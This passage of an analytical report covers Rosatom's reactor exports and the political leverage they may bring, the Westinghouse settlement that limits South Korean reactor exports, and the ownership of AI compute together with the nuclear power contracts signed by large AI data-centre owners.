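Of the four projects, only Rooppur in Bangladesh has produced power. Its first reactor started a chain reaction on 11 October 2026 and joined the grid on 17 November, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026). It initially delivered 350 megawatts, and Xinhua's *Bangladeshi first nuclear power unit joins national grid* (2026) reported that full commercial supply will follow a ten-month trial. At Akkuyu in Turkey, engineers were still testing the first reactor with dummy fuel on 19 November. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, hoped to load real fuel in December, according to World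 Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026).

The four buyers have the least choice over fuel. Siddi and Silvan found in 2024 that only TVEL, a Rosatom subsidiary, made fuel for the VVER-1200. Other manufacturers already supply fuel for some older Russian-designed reactors, and in 2023 the European Union began funding the development of a fully European fuel for Russian designs. Until another company makes VVER-1200 fuel, a buyer's main protection is the fuel it has in storage, which is usually enough for at least a year.

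### Kudankulam and Tianwan

India and China also buy Russian reactors, but on terms that leave Rosatom much less control. In both countries, local organisations control the plants during construction and afterwards. At Tianwan, on China's east coast, the China National Nuclear Corporation builds everything except the part that houses the reactor, which Rosatom supplies and supervises. China paid for its reactors without Russian loans and will make their fuel under a Russian licence. Local companies did about 75 percent of the work on the Chinese reactors that Rosatom helped build a decade ago, and OSW assumes the share has risen since.

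India relies on Rosatom more heavily than China does. Russia supplies the technology for the Kudankulam plant and does most of the building, though the planned local share has reached 50 percent. Russia agreed to finance about 85 percent of the work on the first four reactors but is lending only about half the value of the next two. Siddi and Silvan cite forecasts that Rosatom-built reactors will provide less than 3 percent of India's electricity and less than 1 percent of China's, compared with more than 10 percent in Bangladesh and 42 percent in Hungary by 2040. The Hungarian figure includes both the existing Paks plant and the new one.

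The difference arises largely because India and China already had their own reactor industries when they signed, so each could insist on doing part of the work and could manage without Rosatom if necessary. In Dahlman and Westphal's terms, Bangladesh is still learning to run a plant, while China makes much of the equipment. A first-time buyer lacks that bargaining power, and its companies learn less from a contract that includes everything.

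### Rosatom's share of the market

In February 2026 Rosatom had at least 20 reactors under construction in seven countries, according to CSIS. OSW counted agreements for 22 at the end of 2025. One of the 20, at Rooppur, has since begun to supply power.

Rosatom says that it accounts for nearly 90 percent of the export market. OSW objects that Rosatom's 22 reactors are only about a third of the 60 to 70 under construction worldwide. That comparison understates Rosatom's export share, because the worldwide total includes the many reactors that China and other countries are building for themselves. Few other companies are building reactors abroad, so Rosatom's share of exports must be much higher than a third. Its share of orders is a better measure of how it does against competitors. It won 23 of 31 orders between 2009 and 2018, or 74 percent, according to figures that Siddi and Silvan cite.

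Even that number reflects past business, as OSW found that Rosatom had not signed a binding contract for a new foreign project in five years. CSIS counts one, with Uzbekistan, but Uzbekistan has delayed pouring concrete from March 2026 until at least December, partly because of doubts about the technical readiness of the small reactors it ordered. Earlier customers are also considering other suppliers. Turkey has discussed further plants with Canada, South Korea and China. Kazakhstan picked Rosatom for its first large nuclear plant and CNNC for the next two. This suggests that buying a first Russian reactor does not lock a country into Russian technology for later ones.

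### Sanctions and political influence

The best evidence that reactors bring Russia political benefits comes from the sanctions that followed its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. EU sanctions require every member state's consent. In June 2024 Hungary stopped opposing restrictions on Russian liquefied gas, and in return the EU gave Paks II a "full and general exemption", as quoted by CSIS, so foreign suppliers no longer needed special permission to deliver certain goods and services to the project.

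Turkey also appealed to Washington after the American bank JP Morgan froze $2 billion meant for the Akkuyu nuclear plant. The Turkish government argued that the plant was important to the country's energy security, and in 2025 the United States granted the project an exemption. Russia and Turkey have also arranged for Turkish payments for Russian gas to go straight to the company building the plant.

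Russia did not need to threaten either country to get this help. A government that has promised voters a power station and spent years on it has its own reasons to oppose sanctions that would stop the work. Researchers looking for cut-offs and ultimatums can easily miss this kind of influence.

Yet it is hard to tell how far the reactors caused Hungary's behaviour. Orbán was friendly to Moscow on many other matters, and that friendship may explain both the contract and the exemption. Siddi and Silvan cite research which found that Rosatom is more likely to win and carry out projects where democracy is weakening, so its customers may already differ from other countries before they sign. Bangladesh restricted Russian shipping even though it was borrowing 90 percent of the cost of its Rooppur plant from Russia. Under pressure from the sanctions, it barred a Russian ship carrying material for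 the plant from docking in late 2022, and the following spring it closed its waters to nearly 70 Russian vessels.

The length of the contracts is a weaker argument that Russia gains leverage. Rooppur's reactors should run for 60 years and might get another 20, so a relationship that began with an agreement in 2011 could last into the next century. But more than 40 years of running two Soviet-designed reactors did not stop Finland from joining NATO in April 2023.

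Political scientists who compared American and Soviet or Russian nuclear export policy from the 1950s to 2018 concluded that influence was a main reason for Russia's exports. They argued that the United States lost interest in selling reactors when the end of the Cold War left it without an equal, while Russia gained a reason to compete by means short of war. Between 1990 and 2020, Russia exported 16 power reactors and the United States six. The researchers also argued that an authoritarian government can support its nuclear industry for decades with little opposition at home. Soviet nuclear construction stalled only in the late 1980s, when political reform let citizens protest after the Chernobyl accident. The case studies convincingly explain why Russia sells reactors, but the researchers did not test whether buyers later changed their policies to please Russia.

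Siddi and Silvan came closer to that question by comparing Rosatom's record, drawn from published research and industry data, with the predictions of three theories of international relations. They concluded that Rosatom had mostly followed a business logic and that Russia had not used it as a weapon, even against countries that had imposed heavy sanctions. They found asymmetric dependence in Bangladesh and, to a lesser extent, in Egypt, Hungary and Turkey. They thought the wider relationship between Russia and Turkey made the two sides more equal, since Russia needs Turkish help to get around sanctions. Their article appeared in 2024, before any of the four new plants had produced power, so Russia could not yet have threatened to cut it off.

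### Finland, Hungary and the missing cut-off

A customer can withdraw from a Russian reactor project. In May 2022 the Finnish company Fennovoima cancelled a reactor that Rosatom was to build on the Hanhikivi peninsula, citing Russian delays and the added risks of the war in Ukraine. Lawsuits and a diplomatic dispute followed. Withdrawing was easier because construction had not begun and Finland had other sources of electricity.

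After Péter Magyar replaced Orbán in April 2026, Hungary's new government ordered a full review of Paks II, and by October it was reported to be exploring other suppliers. The policy changed with the government, although the contract and the country's dependence on Russian fuel had not changed. This suggests that the reactors had secured Orbán's cooperation more than Hungary's. Gorchakov suspects that the talk of replacing Rosatom is a way to get better terms. Rosatom has reasons to offer them, because Paks II is its only construction project in the European Union. But publicly, it insisted on 30 November that Hungary has no legal basis for ending the contract, according to Teraz.sk's *Rosatom* (2026). Digges expects a decision by early 2027.

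Hungary's four older reactors make the choice harder, because they run on Russian fuel and Rosatom is due to help extend their working lives. A dispute over the new plant could also affect the old one. Hungary has begun to prepare for that by signing fuel contracts with Westinghouse and the French company Framatome. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia have also turned to Western fuel for their Russian-designed reactors. Ukraine did so first, but its switch to Westinghouse took more than ten years. Alexander Nikitin, another Bellona expert, concludes that a country can replace Rosatom at any stage if it is willing to pay.

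Russia has not stopped nuclear fuel deliveries to European countries that were arming Ukraine, though it has had many chances to. Its gas company, Gazprom, deliberately cut supplies to Europe from 2021, but in early 2023 Rosatom flew nuclear fuel to Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic and publicised the flights as proof of its reliability.

A gas cut-off hurts a country within days or weeks, long before a reactor would run out of fuel, so gas is the quicker threat. Rosatom also depends on foreign sales to grow, and cutting off fuel to even one country would alarm customers worldwide. The lost revenue would matter much less to the Russian state, since Rosatom accounts for only 0.6 percent of the federal budget. Russia's restraint in cutting off nuclear fuel therefore probably has more to do with Rosatom's reputation than with the government's need for money, and it might end in a crisis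 in which Moscow cared less about future orders.

### Western reliance on Russian enrichment

The United States and the European Union also buy from Rosatom. In 2024 its subsidiaries provided about 20 percent of the enriched uranium that American reactors needed and about 15 percent of deliveries to the EU, according to OSW. Russia earned $2.7 billion from enriched uranium exports in 2023, mostly from these two markets. This helps explain why the West has imposed no major sanctions on Rosatom itself.

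Siddi and Silvan describe two main origins of this reliance. Soviet engineers developed an enrichment method that used far less energy than the American and French one, which made their product much cheaper. In 1993, Russia and the United States also agreed to dilute highly enriched uranium from former Soviet warheads and burn it in American power stations. American enrichment plants could not compete with the low prices of this programme, known as Megatons to Megawatts. The last American-owned plant closed in 2013.

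Western countries could not immediately replace Russian enrichment. Siddi and Silvan cite researchers who consider Russia's ability to use enrichment as a weapon to be low, because the world can enrich about 20 percent more uranium than it needs. But the same researchers put Rosatom's share of capacity at 43 percent. If the world needs 100 units of enrichment a year and can produce 120, Russia can produce about 52 of them and everyone else about 68. Without any Russian supply, the other plants could therefore meet only about two-thirds of demand. The actual gap would be smaller because Russia would keep supplying itself and friendly countries, and stocks would delay the shortage.

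Russia itself relies on foreign suppliers. Its mines produce only about a fifth of the natural uranium Rosatom needs, including for export contracts. Rosatom imports much of the rest from Kazakhstan, which also sells to the United States and France and has developed an export route that avoids Russian territory. Rosatom's building projects have also depended on Western parts. When German export checks held up electrical equipment from Siemens Energy for the Akkuyu plant, Rosatom bought replacements from China.

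In May 2024 the U.S. Congress banned imports of Russian natural and low-enriched uranium. The ban took effect that August and lasts through 2040, but the law allows waivers through 2027 to give American buyers time to find other suppliers. Russia responded in November 2024 by limiting its exports of enriched uranium to the United States. OSW calls these limits a dead letter because deliveries continued, and Russia's share of the American market rose again in 2025. From January 2028, American power companies will have to do without Russian uranium unless Congress changes the law. Britain has moved its own deadline forward from 2030 to match.

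## Westinghouse's hold over South Korean reactor exports

South Korea is one of the few countries that can compete with Russia for reactor contracts abroad. It learned the technology from an American company in the 1980s and can now make most of a nuclear plant at home. But it cannot sell its reactors freely, because the American company Westinghouse claims rights in the original design and US law restricts the export of American nuclear technology. In January 2025 South Korea's state nuclear companies settled a long dispute with Westinghouse. The terms reportedly commit them to pay Westinghouse for every reactor they export for at least 50 years and keep them out of most Western markets. The US government has since agreed to support Westinghouse's reactors in return for a share of the company's profits.

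### From licence to export

In 1987 South Korea began a project to build two reactors at Yeonggwang, on its south-west coast, using technology from the American company Combustion Engineering. Korean firms learned to build such plants themselves, and The Asia Business Daily's *Provision of Work and Services to Westinghouse for 50 Years* dates the country's technological independence from this project. Korean engineers then developed a larger model, the APR1400, which produces about 1,400 megawatts. By then they had mastered all four activities that Dahlman and Westphal listed, from running plants to research.

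The Koreans still worked under a foreign licence. After the European group ABB bought Combustion Engineering, they signed a new agreement with it in 1997. The later dispute concerned this agreement, according to Steptoe (2025), the law firm that represented the Korean side. Westinghouse then bought ABB's nuclear business and took over its rights, so South Korea's licensor now also competed with it for customers, selling its own reactor, the AP1000.

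Westinghouse first profited from these rights in the United Arab Emirates, where South Korea's state power company, KEPCO, won a contract in 2009 to build four APR1400 reactors at Barakah. Westinghouse claimed infringement and obtained about $2 billion of the work, or $500 million per reactor. It supplied all the main cooling pumps, the control systems and half the fuel rods. Korean companies later learned to make the pumps and control systems, but this did not change the origin of the design.

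### Two ways to stop a sale

Westinghouse claimed that South Korea's APR1400 reactor derived from Westinghouse technology, so the Koreans owed it royalties on exports. Breezeinflow's *Czech Nuclear Contract Tests Korea's Balance Between Profit and Sovereignty* identifies that technology as System 80+, a Combustion Engineering design. KEPCO's subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), which runs South Korea's reactors, replied that its licence let it export without permission or royalties, according to KED Global.

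Westinghouse could also use American export controls. Part 810, a US Department of Energy regulation, covers nuclear know-how, including know-how that a foreign company received and wants to pass on. A Korean company therefore needs American clearance to export a reactor containing American technology to a third country. The American company has to submit the application, so KHNP needed Westinghouse's help even when the two were competing for a sale.

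In October 2022 Westinghouse asked a US court to stop KHNP from exporting without clearance. The court dismissed the case in September 2023, accepting KHNP's argument that only the US Attorney General can enforce the Atomic Energy Act in court, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse reaches agreement on IP with Korean companies*. A separate arbitration continued, with no final ruling likely before late 2025. Westinghouse could hold up a sale without winning either case, simply by not applying for clearance. In the Korean law journal article *웨스팅하우스 v. 한전·한수원 분쟁의 비판적 분석*, 신 argues that Part 810 can in this way entrench a private company's market power.

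### The Czech deadline

On 17 July 2024 the Czech Republic chose KHNP as preferred bidder for a contract to build two reactors at its Dukovany plant. Westinghouse had also wanted the contract. KHNP offered the APR1000, a smaller relative of the APR1400, and described it as an independent Korean design.

Three weeks later, officials from both countries met at the Department of Energy in Washington. Argonne National Laboratory, one of the department's research centres, had analysed the reactor's blueprints and told the meeting that the design contained Westinghouse technology. This account comes from a confidential briefing KHNP gave to South Korean legislators, which The Asia Business Daily's *What Happened on August 7, 2024* made public. KHNP had an interest in blaming Washington for what followed and did not give legislators the documents they requested about Argonne's finding.

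KHNP hoped to sign the Czech contract, worth $17.1 billion according to Nuclear Engineering International, by March 2025. Even a victory in the arbitration would have come months too late. In early January 2025 the US and South Korean governments signed a memorandum on nuclear exports, and on 16 January Westinghouse (2025) announced a settlement with KEPCO and KHNP. The same day, US energy secretary Granholm (2025) welcomed it in *Signing of the Settlement Agreement*, saying it could lead to joint projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars. KHNP signed the Czech contract in June.

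### The settlement's terms

The companies announced they would drop all legal actions and cooperate on future projects, but kept the terms confidential. Korean newspapers reported the main payments in August 2025, and more details emerged in October during the National Assembly's annual audit of government bodies. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, refused to publish the text, citing trust between the two countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Meaningful Agreement Securing a Foothold in the European Market*.

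| Subject | Term | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Both sides drop all legal actions | Companies' announcement |
| Duration | 50 years, then five-year extensions unless both sides agree to stop | Press accounts of the audit |
| Payments per exported reactor | $175 million technology fee and $650 million in orders for Westinghouse | Press reports, then accounts of the audit |
| Guarantee per reactor | $400 million bank letter of credit | Press accounts of the audit |
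| Markets closed to South Korea | United States, Canada, Mexico, Britain, Japan, Ukraine and the EU except the Czech Republic | Press accounts of the audit; a Westinghouse owner later confirmed that Korean reactors need a waiver in the United States |
| New designs | Westinghouse checks whether small modular reactors and other new models are independent of its technology | Press reports, then accounts of the audit |
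| Fuel | Westinghouse supplies all the fuel for Korean-built plants in the Czech Republic and Saudi Arabia, and half elsewhere | Press reports only |

The extension rule would let Westinghouse keep the agreement in force indefinitely by refusing to end it. The first 50 years alone would run until 2075, 88 years after the Yeonggwang project began. The clause on new designs could extend Westinghouse's control to reactors that Korean engineers have not yet finished, including a small modular reactor, a type built largely in factories. An institution based in the United States would reportedly settle disagreements about whether a design is independent. The Korean team developing the small reactor says it has checked foreign patents from the start and expects no difficulty.

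### What the payments add to the cost of a reactor

Together, the fee and the orders would bring Westinghouse $825 million for each exported reactor. The two Dukovany reactors cost $17.1 billion, or $8.55 billion each, so Westinghouse would receive 9.6 percent of the price. The settlement adds much less than that to the cost, because the $650 million in orders pays for equipment and services that the plant would need anyway.

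The technology fee is entirely an extra cost and equals 2 percent of the reactor's price. The orders add to the cost only if Westinghouse charges more than another supplier would. If it charged 20 percent more, $108 million of the $650 million would be extra. The bank's fee for the letter of credit, at an illustrative 1 percent a year for ten years, would add $40 million. On these assumptions, the settlement adds $323 million, or 3.8 percent, to the cost of a reactor.

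Korean industry loses more than this, since work that goes to Westinghouse does not go to Korean factories. The Czech government wanted local companies to do 60 percent of the work at Dukovany. Without the settlement, Korean companies could have had the remaining 5.2 trillion won of each reactor's 13 trillion won price. The Asia Business Daily calculated that Westinghouse's part leaves them about 4 trillion, a loss of more than a fifth.

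The $650 million in guaranteed orders is worth no more in real terms than the roughly $500 million in work Westinghouse received for each Barakah reactor, because American prices have risen by nearly half since 2010. The 1997 and 2009 agreements also included fees and work for the American side, but according to The Asia Business Daily, neither closed any markets or was almost permanent. The new market restrictions could cost South Korea far more than the fee if they keep it from winning even one large contract. They also leave it seeking customers in the Middle East, Southeast Asia, Africa and South America, where Rosatom can often offer cheap state loans.

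### Criticism and defence in Seoul

Members of the Democratic Party, which came to power after the settlement, called it a "traitorous contract", and other critics called it a "slave contract". Jeon Dae-wook, KHNP's acting president, told legislators that the agreement had many shortcomings but that KHNP had accepted them to win the Czech order. Kim Dong-cheol, the head of KEPCO, said that without a settlement "we could not move forward at all". The new government's industry minister also defended the agreement as a foothold in Europe.

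The companies were probably right that they had no better way to save the Czech contract. They would give Westinghouse $1.65 billion in payments and orders for the two Dukovany reactors, a tenth of the contract's value. But to secure the contract, they also accepted terms that bind all their later exports. The claim about a European foothold is weaker, because the reported terms close every other EU country to Korean reactors. Korean builders can still work in those countries for Westinghouse, as Hyundai Engineering & Construction is doing on projects in Finland and Slovenia.

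Renegotiation would be difficult. Heo Sung-moo, a Democratic Party legislator, said that a lawsuit to cancel the agreement would delay exports indefinitely, including those to the Czech Republic. Westinghouse also needs South Korea, because the American nuclear industry has built few plants in recent decades and lacks experienced contractors. But KHNP has less leverage, because Westinghouse can look for other partners and is the only owner of the disputed rights.

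Korean companies have since been in dispute over the Czech project. On 29 October 2026 KHNP ended talks with a Korean consortium over the construction contract, according to *KHNP ends talks with consortium on Czech nuclear plant construction contract* (2026) in The Korea Herald. Opposition politicians accused KHNP of wanting to favour another company, which it denied, according to *체코 원전 시공사 교체 논란* (2026) in Seoul Shinmun.

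### The US government's share in Westinghouse

Two Canadian companies own Westinghouse, with the investment firm Brookfield holding 51 percent and the uranium producer Cameco 49 percent. American export law applies to Westinghouse regardless of who owns it, because the company and its technology are American. In October 2025 the US government also acquired a possible financial interest in Westinghouse through a binding preliminary agreement (Cameco, 2025).

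Under the agreement, the US government arranges financing for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors in the United States and helps them get permits. Once it has made a final investment decision and signed definitive contracts for that amount, it is entitled to 20 percent of any cash above $17.5 billion that Westinghouse pays its owners. For example, if Westinghouse paid out $27.5 billion in total, the government would receive $2 billion.

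If the government meets these conditions by January 2029 and Westinghouse could then go public at a value of $30 billion or more, the government can require it to do so. The government's profit share would then become a five-year right to buy stock equal to 20 percent of the company's market value above $17.5 billion. At $30 billion, that would be $2.5 billion of shares. In July 2026, Westinghouse filed confidentially for a listing of its own, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026).

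Cameco's chief executive, Tim Gitzel, said the arrangement gave the US government "the right incentives" to support Westinghouse with finance, regulation and diplomacy. The Department of Energy administers the export rule that KHNP must satisfy, and in June 2026 it conditionally offered up to $17.5 billion in loans, mostly to buy parts for as many as ten AP1000s. This gives the government a conflict of interest, since it would profit from Westinghouse's sales, lend to support them and control a South Korean competitor's exports. The conflict cannot explain the 2025 settlement, which came nine months before the profit-sharing agreement, but it could matter the next time KHNP needs clearance.

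### Korean money for American reactors

The United States also needs South Korea's money and builders. In a trade deal with Washington, South Korea promised $350 billion of investment. By August 2026 the two governments were arguing over how to spend part of it on reactors, according to Edaily. Washington wanted AP1000s, with South Korea providing funding and construction, while Seoul wanted KHNP to lead with the APR1400. Seoul feared taking the financial risk while playing a secondary role.

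The framework announced on 30 September gave Washington most of what it wanted. South Korea would provide up to $120 billion for eight reactors in the United States (six AP1000s and two APR1400s). Of this, $100 billion is for construction and $20 billion is a reserve, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). If all eight reactors cost the same, the six AP1000s would cost $75 billion, or $90 billion with their part of the reserve. Korean money could therefore pay for most or all of the $80 billion in reactor projects that the US government needs to earn its share of Westinghouse's profits.

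The two APR1400s would be the first Korean-designed reactors in the United States. Cameco said they would require a one-time waiver under the 2025 settlement, and that Westinghouse would receive about $2 billion of value per reactor in return. This is more than twice the reported $825 million for an ordinary export, though the $2 billion includes long-term fuel supply as well as licensing, engineering and other work. KHNP's leaders had defended the settlement partly as a way into the American market, and they may prove right, though access would be expensive.

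At the National Assembly's audit in October 2026, the opposition People Power Party called the new arrangement traitorous, the same word Democrats had used for the settlement a year earlier. *美 원전 1기당 20억弗 기술사용료 논란* (이, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, also reported that a Korean nuclear contract in Egypt, once promoted as a 3.3 trillion won success, had led to a 1.2 trillion won provision for losses. If margins on other exports are as poor, even a 2 percent fee could determine whether a project makes money.

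The framework is not binding, and the governments have not named sites. They have agreed to cooperate on an advance payment of $10 billion by the end of 2026, mainly for parts that take years to make.

South Korea also hopes to gain influence over Westinghouse by buying part of it. According to another Segye Ilbo article, *韓, 웨스팅하우스 지분 인수 '막판 진통'* (이, 2026), it had considered a stake of more than 15 percent, but the American side offered less. The agreement gives a Korean consortium the option to buy 5 to 10 percent at a 10 percent discount if Westinghouse goes public. *Why Korea's industrial giants want a piece of Westinghouse* (Jo, 2026) reported that SK, Samsung, Hyundai and Doosan companies were considering the purchase, though it would not guarantee them construction work.

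A Korean stake in Westinghouse might make the company less hostile to Korean exports, but it would not give South Korea control of the technology. Japan's Toshiba bought Westinghouse for about $5.4 billion in 2006 and lost heavily when delays and rising costs at American reactor projects drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy in 2017. Lee Jeong-yoon, who heads a Korean nuclear safety group, said in *Korea mulls acquiring Westinghouse stake in US investment package* (Ko, 2026) that even with full ownership, Toshiba never gained access to sensitive American technology such as the reactor design.

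## Who owns AI data centres, and why their owners buy nuclear power

Owning an AI data centre does not bring full control of the technology inside it, as with Toshiba's ownership of Westinghouse. A data centre may be in one country, have an owner from another and use chips designed in a third. The United States leads by all three measures, having received nearly three-quarters of the AI compute sold since 2022. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and American firms design most of the chips. Electricity limits American companies more than money does, and since 2024 the largest have signed long contracts for power from reactors that are running, closed or not yet built. Most other countries rent compute from abroad, and researchers disagree about how much this disadvantages them.

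### Three ways to count compute

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu proposed judging a country's control over AI compute by how much of it is on the country's territory, who owns the data centres, and who supplies the chips. Across the rest of the supply chain, too, a country's companies can hold different positions from those located on its territory. In *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Liu and Turobov linked Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI industry, but found only one in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies held one position, while Vietnam hosted four, including chip assembly and testing.

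The newest figures by territory come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show where many of them go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used these records and estimates of Chinese production to calculate in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but relies more on weaker ones.

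Smuggling makes customs records less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. Researchers use this unit, the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip from 2022, to add up the computing power of different chips.

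Researchers can also count individual sites using satellite images and building permits. China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026). That count came from Epoch AI's database *AI data centers*, which by September covered 86 sites, but these held only 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

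Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, which used company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Google alone held about a quarter. The data exclude smuggled chips and do not record where companies keep their hardware. They also count rented chips under the company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from the big cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

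Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of total compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reported that about three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. China's Huawei has a small but growing share of existing compute. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. These comparisons use the chips' advertised peak speeds, which can differ substantially from actual performance.

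### South Africa by each measure

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu applied their three measures to cloud services that anyone can rent. They used the customer websites of nine large providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, to record which "cloud regions" (clusters of linked data centres) offered AI chips. They found 132 such regions in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to a 2025 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald.

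The census counts every region equally, whatever its size. Only 26 of the 132 regions, a fifth, were in the United States, which has far more than a fifth of the world's compute. The census is more useful for showing who runs data centres elsewhere. American companies ran 63 of the 106 regions outside the United States.

South Africa does well by territory, as the only African country where any of the nine providers offered AI compute, but badly by owner, because all nine are foreign. The census leaves out smaller local companies, one of which might improve the ownership result. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, planned to open an AI data centre in South Africa in 2025, the first of five across Africa at a total cost of $500 million. The centre would give the country some African-owned compute, although Google is one of Cassava's investors. South Africa has no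 control when measured by chip maker, since even Cassava's centre depends on Nvidia.

Location, ownership and chip supply each give a government a different power over a data centre. The South African government can tax and inspect an American-owned data centre in the country, but it cannot overrule a US government order to the owner, and it could not replace the chips if the United States stopped their export.

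Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell "sovereign" AI products to governments worried about depending on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concluded that these products can give a country more control over its data and the machines that process it, but often change how it depends on foreign suppliers without ending that dependence.

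### What a year's delay costs

American companies can build almost anywhere, so their reasons for choosing a site affect which countries get compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, uses a financial model to identify which factors matter most in that choice. It calculates the value over 12 years of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries.

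The model's inputs are the costs of construction, equipment, electricity and staff, along with taxes, expected revenue and the time from project approval to the first running chips. Chips and servers make up about 80 percent of the initial cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. The researchers assumed the owner replaces them every four years, keeps them busy 70 percent of the time, and initially earns $10 an hour from each Nvidia GB200 chip. They discounted future income by 6 percent a year after inflation, to reflect what large technology companies pay for capital.

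| Change to a US data centre | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 percent of it | $172 million |

The delay costs about 5.5 percent of the data centre's value of roughly $10 billion. Discounting alone gives nearly the same figure, because at 6 percent, $10 billion received a year late is worth $9.43 billion, a loss of $566 million. The estimate therefore mostly measures the loss from receiving money later. It excludes customers lost to faster competitors and the better models a developer might have trained in the meantime, so the true cost to an AI developer could be higher.

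Electricity matters less because it is under 5 percent of revenue in the model. Losses rise in proportion to the increase in the power price, from $221 million for a 50 percent increase to $441 million for a 100 percent increase. A company could therefore pay about two and a quarter times the usual American price for power and be no worse off if it started a year sooner.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranked first, with a value 3.5 percent higher than the United States in second place. Finland, Canada and India followed, and Germany was last. The order closely follows the estimated time to first operation, which is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE's result does not account for the recent war between the United States and Iran. In the researchers' scenario of a long war, the UAE fell to sixth.

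The ranking depends on those timelines, and the evidence for some of them is thin. The 20 US projects for which the researchers had start dates took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months on the grid. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because they expected future projects to be slower. Their figure for the Indian grid is based mainly on two data centres built by one company. They had moderate to low confidence in their estimates outside the United States, and the top two places would swap if building there took nine months less.

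Phillips-Robins and colleagues also assumed that a data centre earns the same everywhere, although they found that cloud prices in South Korea were 23 percent higher. Demand affects a data centre's value more than any of the costs do, since 5 percent more revenue raises that value by about 8.5 percent. The finding that delay is expensive is more reliable than the ranking, because it follows from the cost of capital and the high price of the chips.

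### Contracts for existing, restarted and new reactors

A large reactor produces about a gigawatt day and night, enough for roughly ten data centres of the size Carnegie modelled. Other sources of that much steady power are hard to get quickly. In 2023, new American power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. On-site gas turbines can save a year or more, but GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, is sold out through 2028. Most operators treat on-site gas as temporary, and its emissions make it harder for technology companies to meet their climate targets.

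Four agreements show how the companies have turned to nuclear power. The capacities and dates are those the companies announced.

| Buyer | Plant and seller | Capacity | Announced | Supply due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania (Talen) | Up to 1,920 MW | June 2025 | Already running; contract lasts to 2042 |
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois (Constellation) | 1,121 MW | June 2025 | From June 2027, for 20 years |
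| Microsoft | Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania (Constellation) | 835 MW | September 2024 | From 2027, for 20 years |
| Google | Several new reactors (Kairos Power) | 500 MW | October 2024 | First in 2030, the rest by 2035 |

Amazon bought a data centre campus beside the Susquehanna plant in 2024 and wanted to draw power directly from the plant. That November, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected a plan to increase the direct supply, after other electricity companies complained that their customers would have to pay more towards the grid. Under the 2025 agreement, the power goes through the grid instead. Talen bears the risk that the reactors break down, and Amazon commits to buying their output for many years.

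Under Meta's agreement, the Clinton plant will keep supplying the local grid rather than a particular data centre, and Meta will get the right to count the plant's output as clean energy. Illinois electricity customers have been subsidising the plant, and Meta's payments begin when that subsidy ends. The agreement keeps an existing reactor open and pays for a small increase in its capacity, so it adds little new supply.

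Constellation is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, at an expected cost of about $1.6 billion, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. The reactor, which stands next to the one that partly melted down in 1979, closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In November 2025 the US government lent Constellation $1 billion for the project, so taxpayers would share the loss if it failed.

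Google's agreement carries the most technical risk. Kairos Power, which is to build and run the reactors, had never built a power station, and its design uses molten salt instead of water as a coolant. In August 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, agreed to buy the electricity from the first reactor, a 50-megawatt plant in Tennessee. Google's promise to buy from later reactors gives Kairos a reason to build several of the same kind, which should make each one cheaper.

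On the announced schedules, Susquehanna was the only one of the four plants that could supply its customer by late 2026. Carnegie's model accounts well for that agreement, since an existing reactor is the quickest source of nuclear power and a cloud company can afford to pay extra for it. A restart takes several years but is much faster than building a new plant. The model does not explain the agreement with Kairos, whose first reactor will arrive too late for any data centre now under construction. Google probably expects clean electricity to remain scarce in the 2030s, and its promise to buy costs it little if Kairos never delivers.

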